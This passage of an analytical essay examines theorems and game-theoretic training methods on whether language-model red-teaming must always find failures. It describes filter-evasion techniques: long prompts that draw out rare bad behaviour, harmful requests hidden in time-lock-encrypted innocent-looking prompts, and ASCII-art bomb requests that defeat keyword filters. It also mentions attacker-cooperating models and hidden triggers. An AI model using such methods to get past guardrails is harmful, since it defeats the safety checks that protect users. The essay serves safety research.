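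Now suppose instead that the tester has a winning strategy. For brevity, suppose also that the strategy depends only on the text so far, not on who wrote which part. *How Good Is a Strategy in a Game With Nature?* (2020) cites a folk result that, for Borel sets, the large class of sets that Martin's theorem covers, a tester with any winning strategy also has one of this kind. A transcript follows the strategy at a given point if the next symbols are exactly those the strategy would append there.

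Any transcript that follows the tester's winning strategy at infinitely many points is a possible outcome of the game. The opponent writes up to one of these points, the tester replies using the strategy, the opponent writes up to a later point, and so on. All such transcripts are therefore failures. Every other transcript follows the strategy only finitely often. For each n, the transcripts that never follow it after position n form a nowhere dense set, because appending the strategy's reply to any opening longer than n rules them out. These other transcripts are a countable union of such sets, so they form a meagre set, and the failure set is comeagre.

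A tester who moves first has a winning strategy if and only if there is some opening text after which the failures are comeagre among all possible continuations. This is because, after any opening move, the tester is in the position of a player who moves second in the remaining game. The condition is weaker than the one for a tester who moves second from the start. For example, if the failures are the transcripts that begin with 0, a tester who moves first wins by writing 0, while one who moves second loses if the opponent writes 1.

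Swapping the players' roles gives the opponent's conditions.

| | Tester can force a failure exactly when | Opponent can prevent one exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| Tester moves second | failures are comeagre | failures are meagre after some opening text |
| Tester moves first | failures are comeagre after some opening text | failures are meagre |

Winning is harder for a tester who moves second, but that tester's winning strategies can be combined. *Schmidt's game on Hausdorff metric and function spaces* (2019) points out that a second player who can force each of countably many properties can force all of them at once. The tester works on one property per turn and returns to each one infinitely often. A tester who moves first can't always combine strategies this way. For example, they can force a transcript to begin with 0 or force it to begin with 1, but not both.

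Some sets, such as Bernstein sets, satisfy none of the conditions in the table. A Bernstein set meets every perfect set (a non-empty closed set with no isolated points) but contains none, and the same is true of its complement. Any set that is comeagre after some opening text contains a perfect set, so neither a Bernstein set nor its complement is comeagre after any opening text. If the failures form a Bernstein set, neither side has a winning strategy, whichever side moves first.

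The usual construction of a Bernstein set depends on the axiom of choice, and a judge is very unlikely to use such a set to decide what counts as a failure. *The Measure Game* (2019) explains that standard set theory proves one player has a winning strategy in these games for all analytic sets, which include every Borel set.

### Failures that chance almost never produces

A comeagre failure set can have a very small probability, or even zero, despite being large in the topological sense. For example, suppose a transcript fails if, for some n of at least 20, positions n to 2n are all 0. If a fair coin decides every symbol, those n + 1 positions are all 0 with probability 1/2<sup>n+1</sup>. Adding these probabilities over every n from 20 onwards shows that the transcript fails with probability at most 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million.

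The tester can force this failure in one move. If the opponent has written 100 symbols, the tester appends 102 zeros, which fill positions 101 to 202. If the opponent has written only a few symbols, the tester writes zeros through position 40.

Now suppose that a transcript fails only if it has such a block for infinitely many n. The probability of a block for some n of at least m is at most 1/2<sup>m</sup>, which approaches zero as m grows, so random bits produce infinitely many blocks with probability zero. The tester can still force a failure by writing a new block on every turn. However, no finite number of turns determines whether the transcript fails, so a tester with a finite budget would run out of turns before winning.

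Under the reverse rule, a transcript fails when it has only finitely many of these blocks. A random transcript then fails with probability 1, but the opponent can always prevent failure by writing infinitely many of the blocks itself.

Liouville numbers are a classical example of the same mismatch. An irrational number is a Liouville number if, for every n, some fraction p/q with q > 1 is less than 1/q<sup>n</sup> away from it. Koul and Nandakumar note that these numbers are comeagre but have measure zero, so a number drawn at random from an interval is almost never one of them. A player can produce one by choosing decimal digits. On each turn, the player appends enough zeros to bring the number very close to the fraction written so far, and also adds digits to avoid one more rational number.

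Brihaye and Menet give an example that looks more like a conversation. With three symbols, consider the transcripts that consist of finite words, each followed by its reverse. The second player can force such a transcript by repeating each of the opponent's messages backwards. Let p be the probability that a random transcript has this form. The chance of starting with an n-symbol word and then its reverse is 1/3<sup>n</sup>, and the rest of the transcript must have the form too. Summing over n, p is at most p × (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …), which is p/2, so p must be zero.

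Topological size and probability agree for simpler rules called ω-regular, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check while reading the transcript. "Every apology is eventually followed by an insult" is ω-regular, but the zero-block rules are not, because the machine would have to count up to arbitrarily large n. A 2006 theorem by Varacca and Völzer, which Brihaye and Menet build on, implies that a tester moving second can force an ω-regular failure exactly when a random transcript fails with probability 1. *Banach-Mazur Parity Games and Almost-sure Winning Strategies* (2018) states the corresponding result for a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. Since real judges also have finite memory, the difference between topological size and probability probably matters less in practice than the zero-block examples suggest.

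### Testers with limited moves

In the zero-block game, the tester has to more than double the transcript's length on every turn. A tester who could append at most b symbols per turn would soon be unable to do this.

Brihaye and Menet prove that if a tester moving second can win with moves of at most b symbols, for some fixed b, then a random transcript is a failure with probability 1. If coin tosses choose the symbols, the next ones match the winning strategy's reply with probability at least 1/2<sup>b</sup>, whatever the text so far. An infinite transcript therefore contains infinitely many such matches with probability 1, and the argument used to prove the main theorem shows that every transcript that does is a failure.

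A tester moving second therefore cannot force either kind of zero-block failure with bounded moves. The opponent can start with at least b ones (and at least 20), then write a single 1 on every later turn. Any block must then begin after position b, so it needs more than b zeros in a row, but the tester can write at most b before the next 1. Under the easier rule, a tester who moves first can win by opening with 40 zeros if b is at least 40.

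Even if the set of failures has probability 1, a tester with bounded moves may not be able to win. Brihaye and Menet consider transcripts that begin with some zeros and fail if they later contain a longer run of ones. Random bits eventually produce such a run with probability 1. A tester with no limit on move length can also force one by writing one 1 on the first turn, two on the second, and so on. But if the tester can write at most b symbols per turn, the opponent wins by starting with b zeros and writing only zeros after that.

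The ω-regular rules avoid this problem. Grädel and Leßenich (2012) note in *Banach-Mazur Games with Simple Winning Strategies* that the winner of such a game needs only a positional strategy, which depends only on the current state. A machine with finite memory has finitely many states, so the strategy uses finitely many replies, and one of them is the longest. A tester who can force an ω-regular failure can therefore do so with moves of bounded length.

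Another version restricts how precisely the tester can control what comes next. In Brihaye and Menet's probabilistic game, the tester proposes a finite list of continuations with a combined probability of at least α, and the opponent chooses one of them. This seems closer to testing a language model, since a prompt makes some replies likely but rarely guarantees one. For a class of failure sets that includes both zero-block rules, the tester wins if the failure set has probability 1, and otherwise the opponent wins. The tester therefore loses both zero-block games, because their failure sets have probability less than 1.

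When both players' moves are restricted, the tester can win even if the failure set is very small. Suppose each player must write exactly one symbol per turn, and a transcript fails if every even position is 0. The set of failing transcripts is nowhere dense, yet the tester, who moves second, controls all the even positions and wins by always writing 0. In the ordinary Banach–Mazur game, the opponent would win by opening with two 1s.

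Mathematicians have studied similar restrictions in Schmidt's game, where each player chooses an interval whose length is a fixed fraction of the previous one. *Intersection Games and Bernstein Sets* (2023) notes that a player can force some meagre sets in this game, such as the badly approximable numbers. *Schmidt's Game and Nonuniformly Expanding Interval Maps* (2019) lists Schmidt's result that a set is still dense, uncountable and of full Hausdorff dimension if a player can force it whatever fraction the opponent must use. Hausdorff dimension can distinguish between the sizes of sets with probability zero. The Liouville numbers, for example, have dimension 0.

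The required size changes again in the Cantor game, which Brian and Clontz (2022) analyse in *Elementary Submodels, Coding Strategies, and an Infinite Real Number Game*. Alice picks increasing numbers and Bob picks decreasing ones, always above Alice's. Alice wins if her numbers converge to a member of the target set. She has a winning strategy exactly when the set contains a perfect set, and Bob has one exactly when the set is countable. So whether a failure set is large enough for the tester to win depends on what moves each player may make.

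### Testers that are computer programs

So far, a strategy has been any function from texts to replies, even one that no computer could calculate. Koul and Nandakumar require the tester's strategy to be computable, but not the opponent's. They prove that a tester who moves second then has a winning strategy exactly when the safe set is effectively meagre. A set is effectively meagre when a program can list nowhere dense sets that make it up and, for any of those sets and any text, compute a continuation that rules out that nowhere dense set. A tester who moves first needs this to hold only after some opening text. A tester aiming at the Liouville numbers has a computable strategy, because each step is a calculation with fractions.

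In other cases, computability matters a great deal. Some failure set contains every transcript except one, x, yet no program is guaranteed to win. To construct x, list all the programs that can play the game, in an order that returns to each of them infinitely often, and build x in stages. At each stage, add a 0 to x, run the next program on the list as though the opponent had written everything since that program's previous turn, and add its reply to x.

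An opponent who knows x can beat any of these programs. The opponent copies x up to the program's next turn, and the program then writes the next part of x. This repeats forever, so the finished transcript is x, which is safe. A tester who knew x could win by changing one symbol, but no program can compute x. Brihaye and Menet use a similar construction against testers whose replies depend only on the last symbol and the number of turns taken.

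A tester may also have too little time. Moser's *Baire Categories on Small Complexity Classes and Meager-Comeager Laws* studies players whose computing time is polynomial in the logarithm of the text's length, so they cannot read all of a long text. Such a player, moving second, can avoid a set exactly when the set is meagre under a definition with the same time limit.

Limiting the tester's computing time changes who wins. Moser treats an infinite string of bits as the list of answers to a computational problem, one bit for each possible input. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. There are only countably many programs, so P is meagre in the ordinary sense, and a player with unlimited computing power can always produce a string outside it. But Moser proves that P is not meagre under the time-limited definition, by taking any family of time-limited strategies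 and building a problem whose answers contain a reply from each of them, followed by zeros. Since the strategies are fast, the problem is still in P. If failures are the strings outside P, an unlimited tester can force a failure but a time-limited one cannot.

### Does the theorem apply to AI models?

No published work appears to apply the Banach–Mazur theorem to AI models, so any application is a weak inference from the theorem. The main difficulty is that either player in a Banach–Mazur game may write the failing text. In the zero-block game, for example, the tester wrote the zeros. In red teaming, as in the games in *MAGIC* and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a failure has to be the model's own output, so an insult typed by the tester doesn't count.

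Suppose that a transcript fails if the model ever gives a harmful reply. Any finite transcript without one can be extended to include one, so the set of transcripts with no harmful reply is nowhere dense and the failure set is comeagre. In the Banach–Mazur game, the tester wins by writing a harmful reply on the model's behalf. The failure set is the same in a real conversation, but the tester cannot write the model's replies. A model that always refuses will therefore never fail, assuming the judge counts refusals as safe.

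A small failure set doesn't protect a model either. Suppose a lenient judge fails a transcript only if all the model's replies are insults. The failure set is nowhere dense, because a single polite reply keeps a transcript out of it, but a model that always replies with an insult still fails in every conversation.

The theorem fits better if a model will repeat whatever the tester dictates. The tester can then choose the model's words, and the failing text is the model's output, though a judge may reasonably decide that repeating a user's words is harmless. The model's maximum reply length would still limit the tester to bounded moves. If the tester moves second, Brihaye and Menet's result then rules out a guaranteed win unless random text would also fail with probability 1. The tester would also lose this control once the developer trained the model to refuse to repeat harmful text.

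## Does every useful model have failures to find?

Some useful models have no failures. Suppose a model accepts two whole numbers from 0 to 999 and returns their sum. It has only a million possible inputs, so the developer can check them all, and if every answer is right, a tester has nothing to find. Nobody can check a general-purpose language model this way, because it accepts almost any text. Several researchers have tried to prove that such models, or the guardrails around them, must fail on some input. Their premises differ widely, and even the sound arguments help a tester less than one might expect.

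### Drawing out rare behaviour with a long prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a long enough prompt can bring out behaviour that a model almost never shows on its own. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one. The probability of any text s is then

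P(s) = α P<sub>−</sub>(s) + (1 − α) P<sub>+</sub>(s),

where P<sub>−</sub>(s) and P<sub>+</sub>(s) are the probabilities that the bad and good components give to s, and α is the bad component's weight before the model has read anything.

In this picture a single component writes the whole text, so every sentence is evidence about which one it is. By Bayes' rule, once the model has read a prompt s, the odds that its reply comes from the bad component are

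α/(1 − α) × P<sub>−</sub>(s)/P<sub>+</sub>(s).

Training fixes the first factor, but the tester controls the second by choosing s. The best prompt is text that the bad component would probably produce and the good one probably wouldn't.

We can measure this evidence in nats, where one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. Suppose α is one in a million and each token (word-piece) of the prompt supplies 0.1 nat in favour of the bad component, which raises the odds by about 10.5 per cent. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the tester needs 13.8 nats, or 139 tokens, to reach even odds. With 185 tokens, the probability that the bad component writes the reply reaches 99 per cent. If the developer makes the bad component a million times rarer, so that α is 10<sup>−12</sup>, the tester still needs only 277 tokens for even odds.

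The theorem itself counts sentences and gives each one a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Let γ be a negative number that the bad component's average score never exceeds, whatever the prompt. Suppose also that each sentence the bad component writes supplies more than β nats on average. Then for any small ε there is a prompt of about

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the model's next sentence has an average score below γ + ε. Such a prompt must exist because at least one of the prompts that the bad component could write supplies as much evidence as the average.

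Some common defences force the tester to use a longer prompt but don't rule out a successful one. If the developer draws n replies and keeps the best, the bracket grows by ln n. In the token example, the tester needs about 69 more tokens when the developer keeps the best of 1,000 replies. Under some further assumptions, a fixed safety instruction placed before the prompt means the tester needs extra tokens in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's earlier good replies also count as evidence for the good component, so the tester's prompts have to outweigh them.

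Wolf and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from 2023. They trained a copy of it to be disagreeable and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. Their estimates of α and β implied that about three sentences would be enough, and the original turned disagreeable after roughly that many. A standard safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. This is decent evidence that the mechanism operates in a real model, but disagreeableness is a mild failure, and the copy only stood in for a component that nobody knows how to extract. A tester who can't retrain the target model would also have to make the stand-in from another model.

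### What the bad component must be like

Wolf and colleagues summarise their result as covering any behaviour that a model has some probability of showing. Almost every behaviour meets that condition, because language models usually give every token some probability. For example, a harmful reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a probability of 10<sup>−300</sup>. But the theorem also requires a component that stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one through the prompt.

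Suppose each sentence a model writes is an insult with probability one in a million, regardless of the text before it. Insults score −1 and all other sentences score +1. No prompt makes insults more likely, so the theorem's conclusion is false for this model. The model has no bad component in the required sense. Such a component would have a negative average score after every prompt, so more than half its sentences would be insults, and it would write n insults in a row with probability above 1/2<sup>n</sup>. The whole model does so with probability 1/10<sup>6n</sup>. The component's weight could therefore be at most (2/10<sup>6</sup>)<sup>n</sup> for every n, so it must be zero. A tester can still get an insult from this model, but only by sampling repeatedly, and needs about 693,000 sentences for an even chance.

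The evidence can also stop accumulating as the prompt grows. If the first 100 tokens of a prompt supply 0.1 nat each and later tokens supply nothing, the bad component's probability rises from one in a million to about 2 per cent and stays there. A limit of 100 tokens on prompts would have the same effect. Wolf and colleagues allow the evidence per sentence to shrink as the prompt grows, but require the total to increase without limit.

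If a model can write fiction, a longer prompt might well stop adding evidence about which component is writing. A well-behaved component can voice a villain too, and after a page of the villain's lines it may predict the next line as well as the bad component does, so further lines wouldn't distinguish the two. Developers can encourage this by training models on hostile prompts followed by good replies, so that hostile text from a user is no longer a sign of a badly behaved model. On the other hand, Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, and so easier to bring out. They leave that open, and it would be worth testing on newer models.

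### Can a fixed set of guardrails stop every attack?

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack. Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules capable of basic arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Vassilev adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of the theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs.

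A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts x.

Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for even one forbidden prompt x. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stop at the first pair the checker accepts, and output that prompt. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits to store. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. It would output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. The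 checker can therefore never verify the statement, even where it is true.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable truth is about how short a program for producing a prompt x can be, whereas a guardrail has to decide whether x breaks the policy. For example, a one-line program can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb". It blocks all forbidden prompts, including the infinitely many whose complexity the checker can't establish. The proof even assumes that the search program can go through the forbidden prompts in order of length, and a program that can do that could also serve as a perfect guardrail.

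The version for real models, which limit prompt length, has another gap. If short programs can output every forbidden prompt, the statement about x is false, not unprovable. The proof counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't verify the statement, but a checker shouldn't verify a false statement. A length limit also makes the number of prompts finite, so a large enough list could in principle classify them all. Vassilev is right that no organisation has the resources to test every prompt that fits in a modern model's input, but that is because there are too many prompts, not because of incompleteness. Vassilev also notes that the proof doesn't give attackers a method for building a prompt. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, take the result to mean that every fixed defence misses at least one attack, and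 then study defences that developers keep updating.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider guards that inspect a model's outputs. They prove that, for a model that can produce every finite string, a program can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out whether a given output breaks it. If the policy is decidable, the program that decides it can act as the guard. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, we can find out whether a string is forbidden by searching for a prompt and a set of random choices that make the model produce it, then checking whether the guard blocks it.

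The ban on "bomb" is decidable, but a ban on any program that would eventually delete the user's files is not. A program that does a long, harmless calculation and then deletes everything breaks this ban only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine whether another will end. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents that run code: if danger depends on what programs do, no guardrail can be both sound (it blocks every dangerous program) and complete (it blocks only dangerous ones). No finite blacklist can even be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

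Even an undecidable policy doesn't guarantee the tester a failure. The developer can block every program, which stops all the file-deleting ones but also infinitely many harmless ones. Amer and colleagues show that if the policy is undecidable, any guard that lets no forbidden output through must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. They also show two ways to avoid this. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists because there are only finitely many outputs to classify. And a monitor that watches a program run can stop it just before it deletes a file, without having to predict what it will do. Their theorem also doesn't put any positive lower limit on a guard's average error rate, so the mistakes could be too rare to matter.

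### Filters that run faster than the model

The incompleteness and undecidability arguments don't account for running time, but practical filters have to be fast. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) constructs a model that no sufficiently fast filter can protect. The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

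In the standard puzzle, we start with a number r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. The number n is the product of two primes, and anyone who knows them has a shortcut. With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. The shortcut uses (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Dividing 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2<sup>4</sup> is also 16. With very large primes and a large t, the puzzle's creator can still use the shortcut, but cryptographers believe everyone else must do all t squarings one after another.

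The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key derived from the puzzle's solution. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker then replaces the random choices of a program that writes innocent prompts with these bits, so the resulting prompt reads like any other innocent one. The model in the construction recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

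A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. Ball and colleagues require that the filter accept innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that rejects everything. If the time-limited filter accepts 99 per cent of innocent prompts, it must also accept very nearly 99 per cent of the attacker's.

The theorem applies only to filters that run significantly faster than the model. A filter with as much time as the model could solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues reply that such a filter would take as much computation as the model and raise the question of who makes sure the filter is safe. They also prove results for slower filters. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter that runs in polynomial time can detect the prompts if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key that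 the attacker can use. These results assume that somebody has built the model to cooperate with the attacker.

This construction gives the tester an attack that works nearly every time, but only against a model that decodes such prompts and obeys them. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that every useful model behaves this way. It also concerns filters outside the model. A model that decodes the request and then refuses it has not failed. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers should build judgement into the model.

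Real attacks exploit the same gap in ability with much simpler disguises. Vassilev describes an attacker who draws part of a request about bomb-making as a picture made of keyboard symbols and tells the model how to read it. A keyword filter detects only punctuation marks, but the model can work out the word. The cryptographic theorem explains why improving the filter may not stop such attacks as long as the model can decode things that the filter can't.

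Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that check replies. For any model, they construct a second model and a definition of harm under which the second model's replies are harmful but look just like the first model's to any efficient filter, even one slower than the model. The harm is a message hidden behind a much harder time-lock puzzle. This theorem helps a tester very little because an efficient judge can't recognise these failures either. Some real harms may be similarly hard to spot. The paper's example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

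### Do perfectly safe systems have zero volume?

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that perfectly safe systems have zero volume among all systems. A neural network with two adjustable weights can be represented as a point on a sheet of paper, and one with a billion weights as a point in a billion-dimensional space. A set of networks has zero volume, or Lebesgue measure zero, if it is as thin in that space as a line is on the sheet. A randomly chosen point has zero probability of landing on a given line, so if safe networks formed such a set, a randomly chosen network would almost certainly have a failure.

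The theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Yao calls a network robustly safe if its safety margin (the distance from any input to the boundary where failures begin) is at least a fixed amount. Yao first supposes that the safe networks have positive volume. Then there is a density point, which is a safe network where the safe share of a small ball around it approaches 100 per cent as the ball shrinks. Yao argues that a slight change to the weights can always reduce the margin below the required amount, so every ball contains an unsafe network. Yao takes this as a contradiction.

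The proof doesn't rule out a density point. Even if every ball contained an unsafe network, safe networks could still fill nearly all of a ball. And if at least one network has a margin above the required amount, some balls contain no unsafe networks at all. The proof states that the margin changes continuously with the weights, so all networks close enough to that one are also safe, and together they fill a ball of positive volume. This is the opposite of what the proof concludes.

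A single ReLU unit is enough for a counterexample. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, let the output be wx + b (or zero if that is negative), and count any output above 1 as a failure. If the weights w and b can each be anything from −1 to 1, the network has no failures exactly when w + b is at most 1, which is true for 87.5 per cent of the possible weights.

Yao tries to extend the result to systems with a small error rate, but the extension reverses a set inclusion. Every system with an error rate below 1 per cent also has one below 2 per cent, so the second group could still be large even if the first had zero volume. The paper's own simulation also suggests that the extension fails. Of 50,000 simple systems chosen at random, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below the threshold of 1 per cent. If that group had zero volume, the sample should have contained none.

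The paper also has a counting argument, which assumes that only one of all possible input–output rules is safe, but judges usually accept more than one reply to a prompt. If a model can receive eight prompts and has ten possible replies to each, nine of them safe, then 43 per cent of all possible rules are safe on every prompt. That share shrinks quickly as the number of prompts grows, so safe rules may still be rare. But developers don't choose models at random. Yao's argument that training would miss the safe set anyway rests on the axioms that the set is extremely thin and that training paths avoid thin sets.

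Even a correct zero-volume theorem would be of little use to a tester. Computers store each weight with a limited number of digits, so only finitely many versions of any network can run. A finite set of points has zero volume, so every deployed model belongs to a zero-volume set, whether or not it is safe. The safe set's volume also doesn't measure how often the other systems fail. Suppose a system has one adjustable weight, w, and fails on a fraction |w| of inputs. Only w = 0 is perfectly safe, so the safe set has zero volume, but a system with w = 10<sup>−30</sup> fails on only one input in 10<sup>30</sup>.

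### Failures nobody can find, and models with none

A failure can be hard to find even when the tester knows exactly how the model works. Yao describes a system whose input is a list of yes-or-no values and which fails exactly when those values make a certain logical formula false. Proving that the system never fails means proving that the formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem, so no known method is fast for every formula. Yao presents this as an obstacle for developers who want to certify a system, but it is also an obstacle for testers. With 100 values there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible inputs, and perhaps only one fails. Anyone who has that input can confirm the failure, but no known method is sure to find it quickly. Someone who plants a hidden trigger in a model creates the same difficulty deliberately.

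A model that refuses everything never fails if refusals count as safe, and its existence is consistent with every sound theorem here. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, a program that prints the same refusal to every prompt has no bad component, so α is zero. In Amer and colleagues' terms, it is like a guard that blocks every output, which is a legitimate way to let nothing forbidden through. But it contradicts the claim that every policy has some prompt that gets past it. It is also a problem for the zero-volume claim, because a network that scores refusal much higher than any other reply will still refuse after a small change to its weights.

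So a proof that every useful model fails has to show that usefulness forces a failure. This can happen when a harmless request and a harmful one can't be distinguished from the model's input, but the judge can tell them apart. The bank's assistant, for example, received only the latest message, which didn't show whether the caller was the card's owner. If the judge also counts refusing the owner as a failure, any fixed answer fails for one of the two callers. Ball and colleagues create the same conflict for filters by making harmful prompts look innocent. But if the judge has no more information than the model, it has to give the same verdict on both requests, and a model that follows that verdict fails on neither.

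## Can training a model against a tester leave nothing to find?

A model that refuses everything can avoid all failures, but developers want one that also answers harmless requests. They can try to produce one by training the model against an automated attacker that keeps improving. Two papers prove that this training would leave no failures for a tester to find if it reached its ideal end point. The dispute is mostly about how close real training can get.

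Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe *Red Teaming Game* as the first work to study red teaming of language models as a game. A red model talks to a blue model for up to three turns and tries to draw harmful replies from it. The training method keeps a growing collection of red and blue versions. In each iteration, it computes how best to mix the existing versions of each model, trains a new red version against the blue mixture and a new blue version against the red mixture, and adds both to the collection.

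The aim is a Nash equilibrium, as described earlier. Ma and colleagues measure the distance from it by exploitability, the total that the players could gain if each switched to its best strategy while the others kept theirs. Over 15 iterations with a 3-billion-parameter model, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. The real figure may be higher, because nobody can compute a language model's true best strategy, and an estimate based on trained strategies would miss some of the possible gain. The blue model also became less helpful as it became safer, though training on longer conversations reduced this loss of helpfulness.

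### A defender that answers every prompt safely

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every prompt. A judge scores an unsafe reply −1, a safe reply from 0 to 1, and a refusal exactly 0. The game is zero-sum, meaning whatever one side gains, the other loses.

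The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the two sides are at a Nash equilibrium, but the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and make the score −1. Since an attacker at equilibrium can't do better by switching, the score must already be −1. But the defender could raise it to 0 by refusing everything, so the two sides were not at an equilibrium.

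The argument depends entirely on the defender being able to refuse any prompt safely. Given that option, it is not very surprising that the best defender gives only safe replies. The conclusion may be false if refusals can count as failures. For example, under the strict judge, the bank's assistant fails whatever it does, so it also fails at equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues don't want a model that refuses everything, so their training also penalises refusals of harmless requests. In an appendix they treat this as a rule that forbids such refusals, and say that the theorem still applies "verbatim". But the proof relies on a defender that refuses every request, which the rule forbids. We can repair the proof with a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones safely. That defender must be able to tell them apart, which the bank's assistant couldn't do when it saw only the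 latest message.

The size of the penalty matters too. In training, the defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its reply is harmless, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. Let the first amount be 1 and the second w.

| Request and reply | Score | If w = 0.5 | If w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refusal | 1 + w | 1.5 | 3 |
| Harmful request, harmful answer | −1 − w | −1.5 | −3 |
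| Harmless request, helpful answer | 1 + w | 1.5 | 3 |
| Harmless request, refusal | 1 − w | 0.5 | −1 |
| Harmless request, harmful answer | −1 + w | −0.5 | 1 |

When w is below 1, harmless replies always score above zero and harmful ones below, so the original proof works. When w is above 1, a harmful answer to a harmless request scores above zero and higher than a refusal, so a non-negative score no longer means that the reply is safe. The highest-scoring reply is still safe in every row, so a defender that always finds it has no failures, but the theorem doesn't require the defender to find it.

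### Safe on average or safe every time

Language models usually sample their replies at random, so the proof guarantees only that their average score on each prompt is at least 0. *MAGIC* makes this objection and proposes a stricter kind of equilibrium.

Suppose the attacker can ask for either a bomb design or a cake recipe. The best reply to the bomb request is a refusal, which scores 0. A good cake recipe scores 1 and a poisonous one −1. The attacker always asks for the bomb and the defender always refuses, but if asked for a cake recipe, the defender would give a poisonous one 40 per cent of the time.

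This is a Nash equilibrium. Asking for a cake would give an average score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the attacker prefers to ask for the bomb. The defender gains nothing by fixing the recipe, because the attacker never asks for it. But a customer who asks for a cake still has a 40 per cent chance of being poisoned.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the defender to reply as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. *MAGIC* proves that every reply such a defender might give is safe, provided that each prompt has at least one reply scoring 0 or more. For any prompt, the defender can average the highest available score by always giving a top-scoring reply. If it sometimes gave a lower-scoring reply, its average would drop, so it would not be replying as well as possible. Every reply it might give therefore gets the highest available score,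 which is at least 0. In the example, the defender would always give the good recipe.

This closes the gap between safety on average and safety every time, but the guarantee still applies only at equilibrium. *MAGIC* treats an exact equilibrium as generally intractable for large language models and approximates one by training the attacker and the defender in turn. Liu and colleagues also state that their theorem doesn't show that training will converge. Jaques, one of the paper's senior authors, likewise offers the guarantee only "if the game converges" in the 2025 talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*.

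### Dropping the zero-sum rule

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* abandons the zero-sum game in its method, AdvGame, because it makes the attacker's job too easy. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The defender then learns little about the attacks that matter.

In AdvGame, the attacker instead earns its reward by getting the defender to answer a harmful request helpfully or refuse a harmless one. It has to disguise one kind of request as the other, and gibberish helps neither side. AdvGame's judge also chooses the better of two replies instead of scoring each one separately, because language models tend to be better at comparing replies than at scoring them accurately.

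The paper argues that this game has exactly one equilibrium, but doesn't prove that the defender is safe there. Its argument also lets the ideal defender's reply depend on the original request and on whether that request was harmful, while a real defender receives only the attacker's rewritten prompt. This difference matters only when a harmful request and a harmless one could lead to the same prompt.

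### What the trained models could do

All three methods greatly reduced failures, but none eliminated them. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' method, a single model plays both attacker and defender, while MAGIC and AdvGame train separate models for these roles. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, before and after training. The first two columns of results use the jailbreak-like prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark. AlpacaEval gives the model ordinary instructions and measures how often a judge prefers its answers to those of a stronger model.

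| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% → 19.8% | 99.2% → 96.8% | 33.7% → 33.2% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% | 29.9% → 27.6% |

The rows don't give a fair ranking, because the experiments used different judges and settings. Even before training, the measured attack success rate for the same model ranged from 69.6 to 86.4 per cent.

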